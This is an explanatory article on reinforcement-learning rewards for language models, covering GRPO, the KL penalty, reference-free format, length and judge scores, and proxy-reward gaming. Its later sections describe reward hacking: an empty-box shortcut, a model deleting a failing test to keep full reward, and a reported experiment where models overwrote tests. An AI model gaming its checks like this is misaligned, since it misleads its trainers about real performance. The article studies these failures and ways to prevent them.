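# Scoring language models without reference answers: format, length and quality rewards in reinforcement learning

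## How a language model learns from a scored environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program makes an attempt, receives a number that rates the attempt, and changes so that highly rated attempts become more likely. AI companies use it on a large language model after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The number is called the reward, and the code that computes it is called the reward function. In the best-known case, the code compares the model's final answer with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer. Many rewards are reference-free, meaning that the code computes them without such an answer, using only the prompt, the model's text and a record of the run. These rewards score properties such as layout, length or quality as another model rates it.

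### From prompt to weight update

An environment is the package of prompts, interaction rules and reward functions on which a model trains. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI. The environments they describe include a code repository with failing tests and a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. *Environments*, a documentation page for Prime Intellect's open-source environment-building library Verifiers, gives a very small example with a hundred questions of the form "What is 7 + 7?", each stored with its answer. The reward is 1 if the model's last reply matches the stored number character for character and 0 otherwise, so the reply "The answer is 14" scores 0.

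Training on such a question begins when the environment passes the prompt to the model. The model is called a policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model answering a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can give different replies on different tries. Everything the model writes, including its reasoning, is called the completion.

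When the model stops, the reward function returns a score. A rollout is one complete run, from the first token to the score. In longer tasks, a rollout also includes calls to tools such as a search engine, and the environment keeps a record of what happened, called its state. The reward function may use the state along with the text.

The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens in high-scoring completions become more probable and those in low-scoring completions less probable. The updated model writes the next batch. As Lambert points out, the reward usually applies to the completion as a whole, so it does not identify which sentence earned it.

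### Rewards that check a stored answer

The older standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two completions people prefer. In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a simple checking function and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For grade-school arithmetic problems, it compared the last number in the completion with the stored label, and for competition mathematics it checked the final answer in much the same way.

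A third group of prompts in the Tülu 3 mixture included explicit constraints on the reply, such as a minimum word count, and a function checked whether the reply met them. The recipe that gave RLVR its name therefore already had a part that needed no reference answer. The whole mixture contained about 30,000 prompts. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and from 81.1 to 82.4 on the constraint benchmark IFEval. The 70-billion-weight model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5.

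*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. The company trained its experimental model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after text prediction, without worked demonstrations in between. The model received two equally weighted rewards. One was for correctness, judged by comparing the answer with a known result or running a program against stored test cases. The other was for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Each step used 32 questions with 16 completions each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs, a problem known as reward hacking or reward gaming.

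Developers have since replaced both recipes with newer ones, which Lambert describes. They train several specialist models, each with a great deal of reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then teach a single final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Each specialist still learns through the same loop of attempt, score and update.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how often the model earns it. On an easy question it is routine; on a hard one it is a rare success that deserves reinforcement. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm that the Tülu 3 team used, handles this by training an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times in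 that paper), and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of completion i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where r_i is its reward, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.

If two of four completions are right and two are wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right completions (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

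| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A positive advantage raises the probability of the completion, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. In the basic version, every token in a completion receives the same advantage, so an unnecessary opening phrase in a correct solution gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem.

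In the second row of the table, the only successful completion gets a larger advantage than either success in the first row. The third row shows a drawback of dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. The best and worst completions differ by only a tenth of a point, yet their advantages are the same as in the first row, where completions are either right or wrong. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division, so the advantages would be plus and minus 0.5 in the first row and plus and minus 0.05 in the third.

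In the last row all four completions earn the same reward, so both the numerators and the standard deviation are zero. The formula in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, and the advantages come out as zero. The model learns nothing from the group, whether all four completions failed or all four succeeded. Once a reward has reached this point, it is saturated. The people Barber and Denain interviewed choose task difficulty with this in mind, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

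The formula contains only r, whatever r measures, and has no term for correctness. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of faulty checkers, similarly observe that in RLVR, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### The KL penalty

Nothing so far stops the model from drifting a long way from where it started, for instance into strange text that happens to score well. The customary restraint is a penalty on the distance between the policy and a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of the run. The literature calls this copy the reference model. It has nothing to do with a reference answer, and "starting model" is a safer name. With the penalty, training maximises

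average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over completions the policy has written, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the starting model's probability. At the start of training the two models assign the same probabilities, so the penalty is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the policy can still gain reward, but is penalized for making a response more likely if the starting model gave it a low probability.

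Suppose the starting model would write a completion once in a thousand tries and the policy now writes it once in ten. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. If β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for that completion is about 0.18, a noticeable deduction from a reward of 1. If β is 0.001, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty is less than 0.005. The effect in a real GRPO run differs somewhat because GRPO applies the penalty alongside the advantage rather than inside the reward, but the example shows the rough proportions. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point in stages.

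The penalty exists because rewards have errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert and colleagues saw something similar even with checked answers. As they lowered β and the model moved further from its starting point, its average score across all their benchmarks usually fell, even though training had improved the rewarded skill.

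Many practitioners still leave the penalty out. Hugging Face's widely used training library sets β to zero by default, and its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, cites several studies in which GRPO worked well without the penalty. Those studies trained on problems with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence for omitting it when the reward matches the designer's intent less closely. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also gives a technical reason to keep the penalty, which could stabilise training when the completions came from an out-of-date copy of the policy, as happens when generation and updating run in parallel.

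### Doing without the stored answer

Cost is one reason to give up checked answers, even though they work well. Most of the figures that Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, which covers the prompt and the means of grading it. Code that counts words can grade one more prompt for almost nothing. But the same article cites an estimate of about $2,400 per task for computing during training, and a cheap reward that teaches the wrong thing wastes that money.

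The second reason is that many tasks have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same document may share almost no phrases, so scoring either against a stored reference summary would penalize harmless differences. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which develops a reward for such tasks, notes that exact reference answers may be unavailable or insufficient. This problem arises even in programming. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, though some are better engineered than others.

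Designers sometimes also care about form for its own sake. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the full R1 model, the DeepSeek team added a reward equal to the share of words in the desired language. The reward slightly reduced accuracy, but the team kept it because people preferred the result. A stored answer could not have helped, and the score closely matched what the designers wanted. The code for such rewards is short. Hugging Face's sample functions include one that returns the number of tokens and another that checks for a pair of tags, and only the function that checks correctness needs a stored answer.

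An everyday task shows how these scores behave when the goal is wider than form. A prompt contains an email and asks for a 100-word summary as JSON, a plain-text notation of names and values that other programs can read. In the email a supplier explains that Tuesday's delivery will come on Friday, and asks for the new warehouse address by noon on Wednesday. Nobody has written a model summary. Three scores are available anyway:

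- Format: 1 if the completion is valid JSON with a field named "summary", otherwise 0.
- Length: 1 for exactly 100 words, less 0.01 for every word above or below, and never under 0.
- Quality: a mark from 0 to 1 from a judge, a second language model that reads the email and the summary.

Now let the policy write four completions and apply the two scores that need no judge.

| Completion | Format | Length |
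|---|---|---|
| Accurate, JSON, 100 words | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the new delivery day as Thursday, JSON, 100 words | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate, JSON, 140 words | 1 | 0.6 |
| Accurate, plain text, 100 words | 0 | 1 |

With the format score alone, GRPO gives the first three completions an advantage of +0.58 and the plain-text one −1.73. With the length score alone, the 140-word summary gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. In both cases, the summary with the wrong day gets the same advantage as the accurate one in the first row, and the only negative advantage goes to an accurate summary. A judge might detect the error by comparing the summary with the email, or it might reward the confident prose. After enough updates, nearly every completion will be JSON of about 100 words, and both the format and length scores will be close to their maximum whether or not the summaries have the day right, because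 neither score measures accuracy.

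## What can be scored without a reference answer

The format and length scores in the email example use only the text of the completion, and the judge uses the email as well. All three have the form

R(prompt, completion, state)

where R is the reward. The state might include the number of turns or the files left in a sandbox (an isolated computer on which the model can run commands). A reward that checks arithmetic against a stored result has one more input:

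R(prompt, completion, state, answer)

A reference answer is information that someone prepared before the run, such as a single number, a sample essay or a set of test cases with their expected outputs. A reference-free reward does not use one, so it must distinguish good completions from bad ones using only the prompt, the completion, the state and whatever is built into the scoring function.

### How the libraries pass these inputs

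In the older interface of the Verifiers library, the author of a reward function chooses its inputs by naming them. A function with the arguments `completion` and `answer` receives those two. The other basic names are `prompt`, `state` and `info`, the last of which holds any extra data the author wants to store. According to Prime Intellect, a row of the data set can have `answer`, `info`, both or neither. The format score for the email task takes a single argument:

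```python
import json

async def format_reward(completion) -> float:
    try:
        reply = json.loads(completion[-1]["content"])
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0
    return 1.0 if isinstance(reply, dict) and "summary" in reply else 0.0
```

The README for version 0.1.7 of Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*, from November 2025, lists "format compliance checking, completion quality assessment, or length-based rewards" as examples of scoring that needs neither `answer` nor `info`. According to the July 2025 README, when the library's creator, William Brown, published it under his own account, willccbb, every row still needed one or the other. The note is no longer in the official repository. By April 2026, Prime Intellect had cut the README to a short introduction and moved such details to the documentation.

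Version 0.1.7 supplies an empty string when a row has no answer. A sample function in the documentation returns 1 if the answer occurs anywhere in the completion, and in Python the empty string occurs in every string. If a row lost its answer by accident, that function would give every completion a 1, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, scores completions in batches. A reward function receives a list of prompts, a list of completions and every other column of the data set under the column's own name, and it returns a list of numbers. Hugging Face gives an example that compares completions with a column called `ground_truth`. A function that has no use for such columns can collect them in a catch-all argument and ignore them, as in this length score for the email task:

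```python
def length_reward(completions, **kwargs):
    return [max(0.0, 1 - 0.01 * abs(100 - len(text.split())))
            for text in completions]
```

The first example in an older version of the guide rewarded completions for being close to 20 characters long and ignored the completions in its data set. The score above has a small flaw. It counts each stretch of text between spaces as a word, so in ordinary JSON it also counts the field name. As a result, a 100-word summary scores 0.99 and a 99-word summary scores 1.

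Verifiers changed its interface in July 2026. In *verifiers v1*, the announcement of the new design, Prime Intellect describes a single record of the run, the trace, which contains every message and tool call. The reward function receives the trace. A reference answer is no longer a standard input but a field that the author may add to the task's data. The quality score for the email task leaves that field out. The code below adapts an example from Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*:

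```python
import verifiers.v1 as vf

class SummaryJudge(vf.Judge[float]):
    prompt = """Email and instructions: {question}
    Summary: {response}
    Rate the summary from 0 to 10. Reply with the number only."""

    def parse(self, response: vf.JudgeResponse[float]) -> float:
        return float(response.text) / 10

class SummaryConfig(vf.TaskConfig):
    judge: vf.JudgeConfig = vf.JudgeConfig(model="openai/gpt-5-mini")

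class SummaryTask(vf.Task[vf.TaskData, vf.State, SummaryConfig]):
    @vf.reward
    async def quality(self, trace: vf.Trace) -> float:
        judge = SummaryJudge(self.config.judge)
        result = await judge.evaluate(
            trace=trace,
            question=self.data.prompt_text,
            response=trace.last_reply,
        )
        return result.parsed
```

A reward is reference-free if no stored answer affects the score by any route. The function's argument list alone is not enough to determine this. In the older Verifiers interface, according to Prime Intellect's documentation, the state object also gives access to the row's inputs, so a function that takes only `state` can still look up `state["answer"]`. Conversely, a sample function in Prime Intellect's guide takes `answer` as an argument but never uses it.

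### When the score matches the goal

Some reference-free rewards measure exactly what the designer wants. If a prompt asks for exactly 100 words and only the length matters, a correct word count is enough to score the response. A reference answer would add nothing, because any 100-word text is equally good. Similarly, checking for valid JSON is enough when the output only needs to be readable by another program. In these cases, the designer only has to define the property carefully enough to avoid mistakes like the miscounted field name.

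In other tasks the goal is a correct answer, and a program can check the completion against the prompt without a reference answer. For a Sudoku, the program confirms that the digits given in the prompt are unchanged and that each row, column and 3×3 box contains the digits 1 to 9. Similarly, if the prompt asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, the program can multiply the numbers in the completion. The pair 89 and 97 passes. Without the condition "greater than 1", 1 and 8,633 would pass too.

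Formal proofs can also be scored without a reference answer. The prompt states a theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. The reward function must also check that the model proved the theorem it was given without adding assumptions.

Checking a response against the prompt can be fairer than comparing it with a stored answer. Suppose the prompt asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 60. If the stored answer is "6 and 10", a response of "5 and 12" would be marked wrong, even though multiplying the numbers shows it is correct.

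A stored answer may also be just a calculation done in advance. In Prime Intellect's addition environment, the code that writes the question "What is 7 + 7?" also fills in the answer, as two times seven. The reference answer is a convenience, because the reward function could read the two numbers from the prompt, add them and give the same scores. The height of a particular mountain, however, can't be calculated from the prompt.

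Many reference-free rewards, though, are proxy rewards, which measure one property in place of the designer's goal. A designer may reward long reasoning in the hope that it is careful, or tags around the answer in the hope that an orderly reply will be correct. Such rewards help only to the extent that the property correlates with the goal.

The same scoring function can measure one goal exactly and be a proxy for another. The length score exactly measures whether a response meets the instruction "write exactly 100 words", but it is only a proxy for "write a good 100-word summary". The email task has several goals, including JSON format, length and accuracy. Accuracy can be checked against the prompt, because the email gives the delivery day as Friday. But no simple program can recognize every way a summary might phrase that fact, so in practice the designer must use a judge or a proxy to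 score accuracy.

### Keywords, unit tests and knowledgeable judges

Some rewards are harder to classify. One of Prime Intellect's sample functions scores a completion by the share of required keywords it contains. The keywords are stored in `info`, so the function uses data beyond the prompt, the completion and the state. Whether the keywords count as a reference answer depends on where they come from.

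If the prompt tells the model to use the words "Friday", "Wednesday" and "warehouse", a stored list of those words only repeats the prompt, and a program could extract it from there. The same is true of a word limit that varies from prompt to prompt. In version 1 of Verifiers, Prime Intellect keeps everything specific to one row in the task's data, so the limit would be stored there with any reference answer, even though it contains no information that isn't in the prompt.

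If the prompt asks only for a summary and the designer privately lists the words a good one should contain, that list is part of a reference answer. Another of Prime Intellect's sample functions builds such a list directly from the stored answer, splitting it into words and giving credit for each one found. The list is also only a proxy for a good summary. A summary can contain all three keywords and score 1 while getting both days wrong, by moving the delivery to Wednesday and asking for the warehouse address by Friday.

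Scores based on unit tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should, can also depend on a reference answer indirectly. OpenEnv is an open-source framework in which environments run on their own servers. Its reward functions, described in Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, take the model's action and the environment's observation, with no argument for a reference answer. One example divides the number of tests passed by the total, taking both numbers from the observation. If each test compares the program's output with a stored expected output, that stored output is a reference answer, and it affects the score through the environment.

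A test doesn't need an expected output. For a sorting program, the environment can generate a random list and check that the result is in order and has the same items as the original list. This check follows from the task itself, as the Sudoku check does. Whether or not the tests use expected outputs, a program that passes them may still fail on untested inputs, so the pass rate is a proxy for whether the program always works.

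In the word game Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a secret five-letter word. In Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the environment holds the secret word, which is the reference answer, and records 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The reward function reads only that number.

A judge is even harder to classify, because it may have learned the answer in training. One of Prime Intellect's sample judges receives a question, the stored answer and the model's response, and replies yes or no. Deleting the line with the stored answer makes the reward reference-free by definition. The verdicts would hardly change for the documentation's sample question, "What is 2+2?", because any capable judge can add. But the same judge may not have learned what a particular hospital charged for an operation in 1987, and would then have to rely on features of the response,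 such as fluent prose or a confident tone. One judge can therefore check correctness on some prompts in a data set and score a proxy on others, without the code showing which.

### The invariance argument

The Thursday summary in the email task tied with the accurate one on format and length. The general argument behind such ties has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the completion only through some property, such as its word count.
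2. Two completions for the same prompt have that property to the same degree.
3. One of the completions is true and the other is false.

The true and the false completion therefore earn the same reward. If f is the property, the first premise is that the reward is R = g(f(completion)) for some function g. Both completions have the same value of f, so they have the same R.

During training, GRPO gives the two summaries equal advantages if they are in the same group, because their rewards are equal. Adding more proxies does not necessarily break the tie. A score that combines format and length would still be equal for the two summaries, because they match on both.

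With the KL penalty, one can work out where training would end up if it reached the exact maximum of average reward minus the penalty. The best policy gives a completion c the probability

p(c) = p₀(c) × exp(R(c) / β) / Z

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, β is the weight of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two completions with equal rewards, the exponential factors are equal and cancel when one probability is divided by the other. If the starting model wrote the Friday summary three times as often as the Thursday summary, the trained model does too.

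Real training only approximates this. Without the penalty, the ratio can drift in favour of the completion that the model writes more often, whether or not it is true, because that completion takes part in more updates.

A format reward can still raise accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 completions from the starting model, 60 are JSON, of which 45 have the day right, and 40 are plain text, of which 10 have it right, so the model is right 55% of the time. If the reward makes every completion JSON and leaves the proportions among the JSON completions unchanged, accuracy rises to 45 out of 60, or 75%. True and false JSON summaries still earn the same reward, so the gain comes entirely from a correlation between JSON and accuracy that existed before training. If the plain-text summaries had been more accurate, the same reward would have lowered accuracy.

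The third premise fails for rewards that measure their goal exactly, because two completions with the same score can't differ in whether they meet the goal. For example, two filled grids that pass the Sudoku check are both correct, and two texts of exactly 100 words both meet a 100-word target. The argument therefore doesn't apply to these rewards.

When a judge does the scoring, the first premise is the most open to question. A capable judge responds to many features of a text, and some of them may depend on the truth. The argument still applies to errors the judge cannot detect, provided the two texts don't differ in any other way that changes the judge's score.

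A reward function that uses a stored answer can still give good and bad replies the same score. Prime Intellect's sample check tests whether the stored answer appears anywhere in the reply. If the question is "What is 2+2?" and the stored answer is "4", the replies "4" and "14" both earn 1. Even a perfect comparison of final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. A stored answer lets the function distinguish between more replies, but the designer still has to choose a property that separates right replies from wrong ones.

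### Scores read from the state

In longer tasks, much of what matters happens between the prompt and the last message. Verifiers' older interface automatically counts turns, total tool calls and calls to each tool, where they apply. It logs these counts as metrics, which don't affect training unless the environment's author also uses them in a reward.

The sample function with the unused `answer` argument does so. It allows ten steps and scores the share left over, so a rollout of two turns earns 0.8 and a rollout of ten or more earns 0. Here is what GRPO would make of four rollouts if this were the only reward:

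| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task in 6 turns | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| Gives a wrong answer after 6 turns | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| Gives up after 1 turn | 0.9 | +1.49 |
| Is still working after 10 turns | 0 | −1.33 |

Only rollouts that give up get a positive advantage. Using fewer turns is better only among rollouts that solve the task, and the function has no information about which ones did. It also reads the turn count from the name `turn`. If the environment doesn't use that name, the count defaults to 0 and every rollout gets the full reward of 1. This could easily happen, since a later example from the same library gets the number of turns from the length of a list called `trajectory`.

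Counting tool calls has a similar weakness. A search that finds the needed fact counts the same as a pointless repeat of an earlier search, so a reward for making calls could teach a model to search more often without finding any more of the information it needs.

In Echo, Hugging Face's simplest environment, the model is prompted to echo "Hello World!", and the reward depends on the length of the message it sends to a tool. "Jello World!" is also 12 characters long, so it earns the same reward. Echo only demonstrates the interface, but a real environment with this reward would not teach the model to copy the right words.

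A Hugging Face guide recommends scoring the final state wherever possible and letting the model choose how to reach it, because a check for particular steps would penalise a better strategy that the designer had not thought of. The guide also reports that in experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gave a cleaner training signal than partial credit.

For some tasks, the final state is enough to determine the score. In chess, the rules determine who won from the moves played, so no reference game is needed. OpenEnv has a class for such delayed rewards, which collects the actions and observations and scores them once the environment marks the episode as done. If a faulty environment never marks it as done, the scoring code never runs, and even a won game earns only the intermediate reward, which is 0 by default.

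A sandbox allows more varied checks. Version 1 of Verifiers can run programs in the sandbox and read and write files there, so an environment can test whether a requested spreadsheet exists and has the right columns, or whether a program runs. The column check measures the goal itself if the user asked only for those columns, but it is a proxy if the user wanted correct sales figures.

The state is also only as reliable as the code that records it. The complete example in OpenEnv's tutorial has a placeholder where a real environment would run the model's program. The placeholder treats any text containing "def ", the word that begins a Python function, as a program that compiles and passes all three tests. The reward function uses those results, so a single line of nonsense containing "def " gets full marks.

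A model with access to tools may be able to change the state used to compute its reward. Prime Intellect built version 1 so that the environment can intercept and rewrite certain tool responses before they reach the model, and lists mitigating reward hacks as one use. But changes to the files being scored need a different defence. Suppose a program passes nine of its ten tests, and the model can write to the folder that holds the tests. OpenEnv's sample score, the fraction of tests passed, is 0.9. If the model repairs the program, the score becomes 10/10. If the model deletes the failing test, the score becomes 9/9, which gives the same reward even though the program is still broken. The environment can prevent this by keeping the tests outside the sandbox until the model has finished.

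## When optimising a proxy reward helps and when it is gamed

The JSON reward in the earlier calculation raised accuracy because JSON completions were already right more often than plain-text ones. A short formula gives the size of this effect and shows when it stops or reverses.

### The covariance rule

Let R be the proxy reward of a completion and Q its true quality, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tilting a policy towards R means multiplying the probability of each completion by exp(tR), where t is positive, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A small t shifts the policy slightly. The earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty is a tilt with t = 1/β, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy reaches the maximum.

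When t is small, exp(tR) is close to 1 + tR. If E stands for an average under the current policy, the average quality after the tilt is about

(E[Q] + t E[QR]) / (1 + t E[R]) ≈ E[Q] + t (E[QR] − E[Q] E[R])

The last bracket is the covariance of R and Q, so

change in average quality ≈ t × Cov(R, Q)

The covariance is positive if completions with above-average reward tend to have above-average quality, and negative if they tend to be worse. For larger tilts, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the exact change in average quality as the covariance of Q and exp(tR) divided by the average of exp(tR). The simple rule also holds at every later point if one recalculates the covariance under the policy at that point.

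Suppose a prompt poses a mathematics problem and asks the model to put its final answer in a box, a layout command that makes the answer easy to find. The reward is 1 for any completion with a box and 0 otherwise. The current policy writes four types of completion:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed | 40% | 20% |
| Unboxed | 5% | 35% |

The average reward is 0.60, the average quality is 0.45, and 40% of completions score 1 on both. The covariance between reward and quality is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.45 = +0.13. A tilt of t = 0.1 should therefore raise accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, from 45% to 46.3%, which matches the exact calculation.

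Boxed completions are right 67% of the time and unboxed ones 12.5% of the time. If training makes boxes more common without changing those two rates, accuracy climbs towards 67%. This gain comes from writing fewer unboxed completions, not from getting better at mathematics. As boxes become more common, the covariance between reward and correctness shrinks, to 0.09 when 80% of completions have a box and to zero when all of them do. Every completion then earns 1 and the reward is saturated, with a third of the answers still wrong.

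GRPO compares completions of the same prompt, so only the covariance within each prompt matters. For example, a model might always get an easy question right and box its answer 90% of the time, but always get a hard question wrong and box its answer 10% of the time. Pooling the two questions gives a covariance of +0.20 between boxing and correctness. Within each question the covariance is zero because accuracy doesn't vary, so a reward for boxes would give the model no training signal about correctness.

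### A shortcut that earns full reward

Suppose 0.1% of completions contain only an empty box, as part of the 20% that are boxed and wrong. The scheme above gives them the same reward of 1 as other boxed completions, so tilting preserves the proportions among boxed completions, and empty boxes rise only from 0.1% to 0.17% of the total.

A small change to the reward makes optimisation favour empty boxes over boxed answers with working. Suppose the designer also penalises length, so that a boxed completion with working scores 0.8, an empty box scores the full 1 and an unboxed completion still scores 0. The table shows the exact result of tilting the starting policy towards this reward by increasing amounts.

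| t | Empty boxes | Average reward | Accuracy | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.48 | 45% | +0.104 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 54% | +0.077 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.80 | 66% | 0.000 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.82 | 61% | −0.010 |
| 30 | 40% | 0.88 | 40% | −0.032 |
| 40 | 83% | 0.97 | 11% | −0.019 |

At first, the reward depends mainly on whether a completion has a box, and boxed completions are more accurate. By t = 7, almost every completion has a box. The only way left to raise the reward is to replace worked answers with empty boxes, which are always wrong, so the covariance between reward and accuracy turns negative. The average reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this change.

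*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains such reversals geometrically. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal. In the box example, training reaches a face when no unboxed completions remain.

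With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, t would be 25. The best policy under the penalty would then leave the box empty in about 20% of its answers and be right 54% of the time. A real run may stop long before reaching that policy, or may never sample an empty box.

### Whether training finds the shortcut

GRPO can only reinforce completions that the model has written. If a shortcut appears in 0.1% of completions, the chance that a group of eight completions contains at least one example is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. If it appears in 5%, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about a third. This chance grows during training because each reinforced example makes the shortcut more likely to appear again.

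One example can have a large effect. In a group with seven worked answers at 0.8 and one empty box at 1, the empty box gets an advantage of +2.65 and each worked answer gets −0.38. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so a lone success among seven complete failures would also get +2.65.

Rare shortcuts are also more likely to appear in long runs. R1-Zero generated 512 completions per step for 10,400 steps, more than five million in all. A type of completion with a frequency of 0.1% would appear in about 40% of the steps, and one with a frequency of one in a million would appear about five times in the whole run, though five isolated examples might have no lasting effect.

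Earlier training can introduce a model to ways of gaming its reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on programming tasks in which the model could overwrite the tests. Researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance only stopped improving. The counts are too small to show that the examples made cheating more common, but cheating did more damage in the models trained on them.

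### Why almost any proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is nearly impossible to write a proxy that never rises while true quality falls. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders by average reward.

Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current step, and a set of allowed policies that contains an open set. Roughly, the last condition means that around some policy, every small change in the probabilities gives another allowed policy. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the allowed policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same average reward and so provides no training signal.

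Under the box reward, for example, moving one percentage point of probability in the first table from "unboxed and right" to "boxed and wrong" raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.61 and lowers accuracy from 45% to 44%. Average reward and accuracy are both linear in the probabilities, so a shift like this exists whenever they rank policies differently. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't rule out such shifts, because that set also contains an open set of policies.

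With a finite list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever reversing its ranking. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks two combinations in the wrong order, though it ties some that the owner would not. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

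Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A reward counts as hackable if the two functions order any pair of policies differently, even if training would never move from one to the other, so a hackable reward may never cause trouble in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a real language model, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible completions and can't adjust every probability independently. But gaming the box reward only requires shifting probability between a few broad types of completion.

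### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and falls as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its labels for pairs of completions. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the scores from the large reward model.

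They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n completions from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and confirmed it with n up to 60,000. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the model stop moving away from that starting point earlier, though the team warns that this result may depend on its settings.

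Some errors in the proxy would not have made true quality peak and then fall. If the proxy were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still select for quality, only less efficiently. Gao and colleagues conclude that the observed fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from errors that favour particular outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every completion does no harm, because it still ranks them perfectly.

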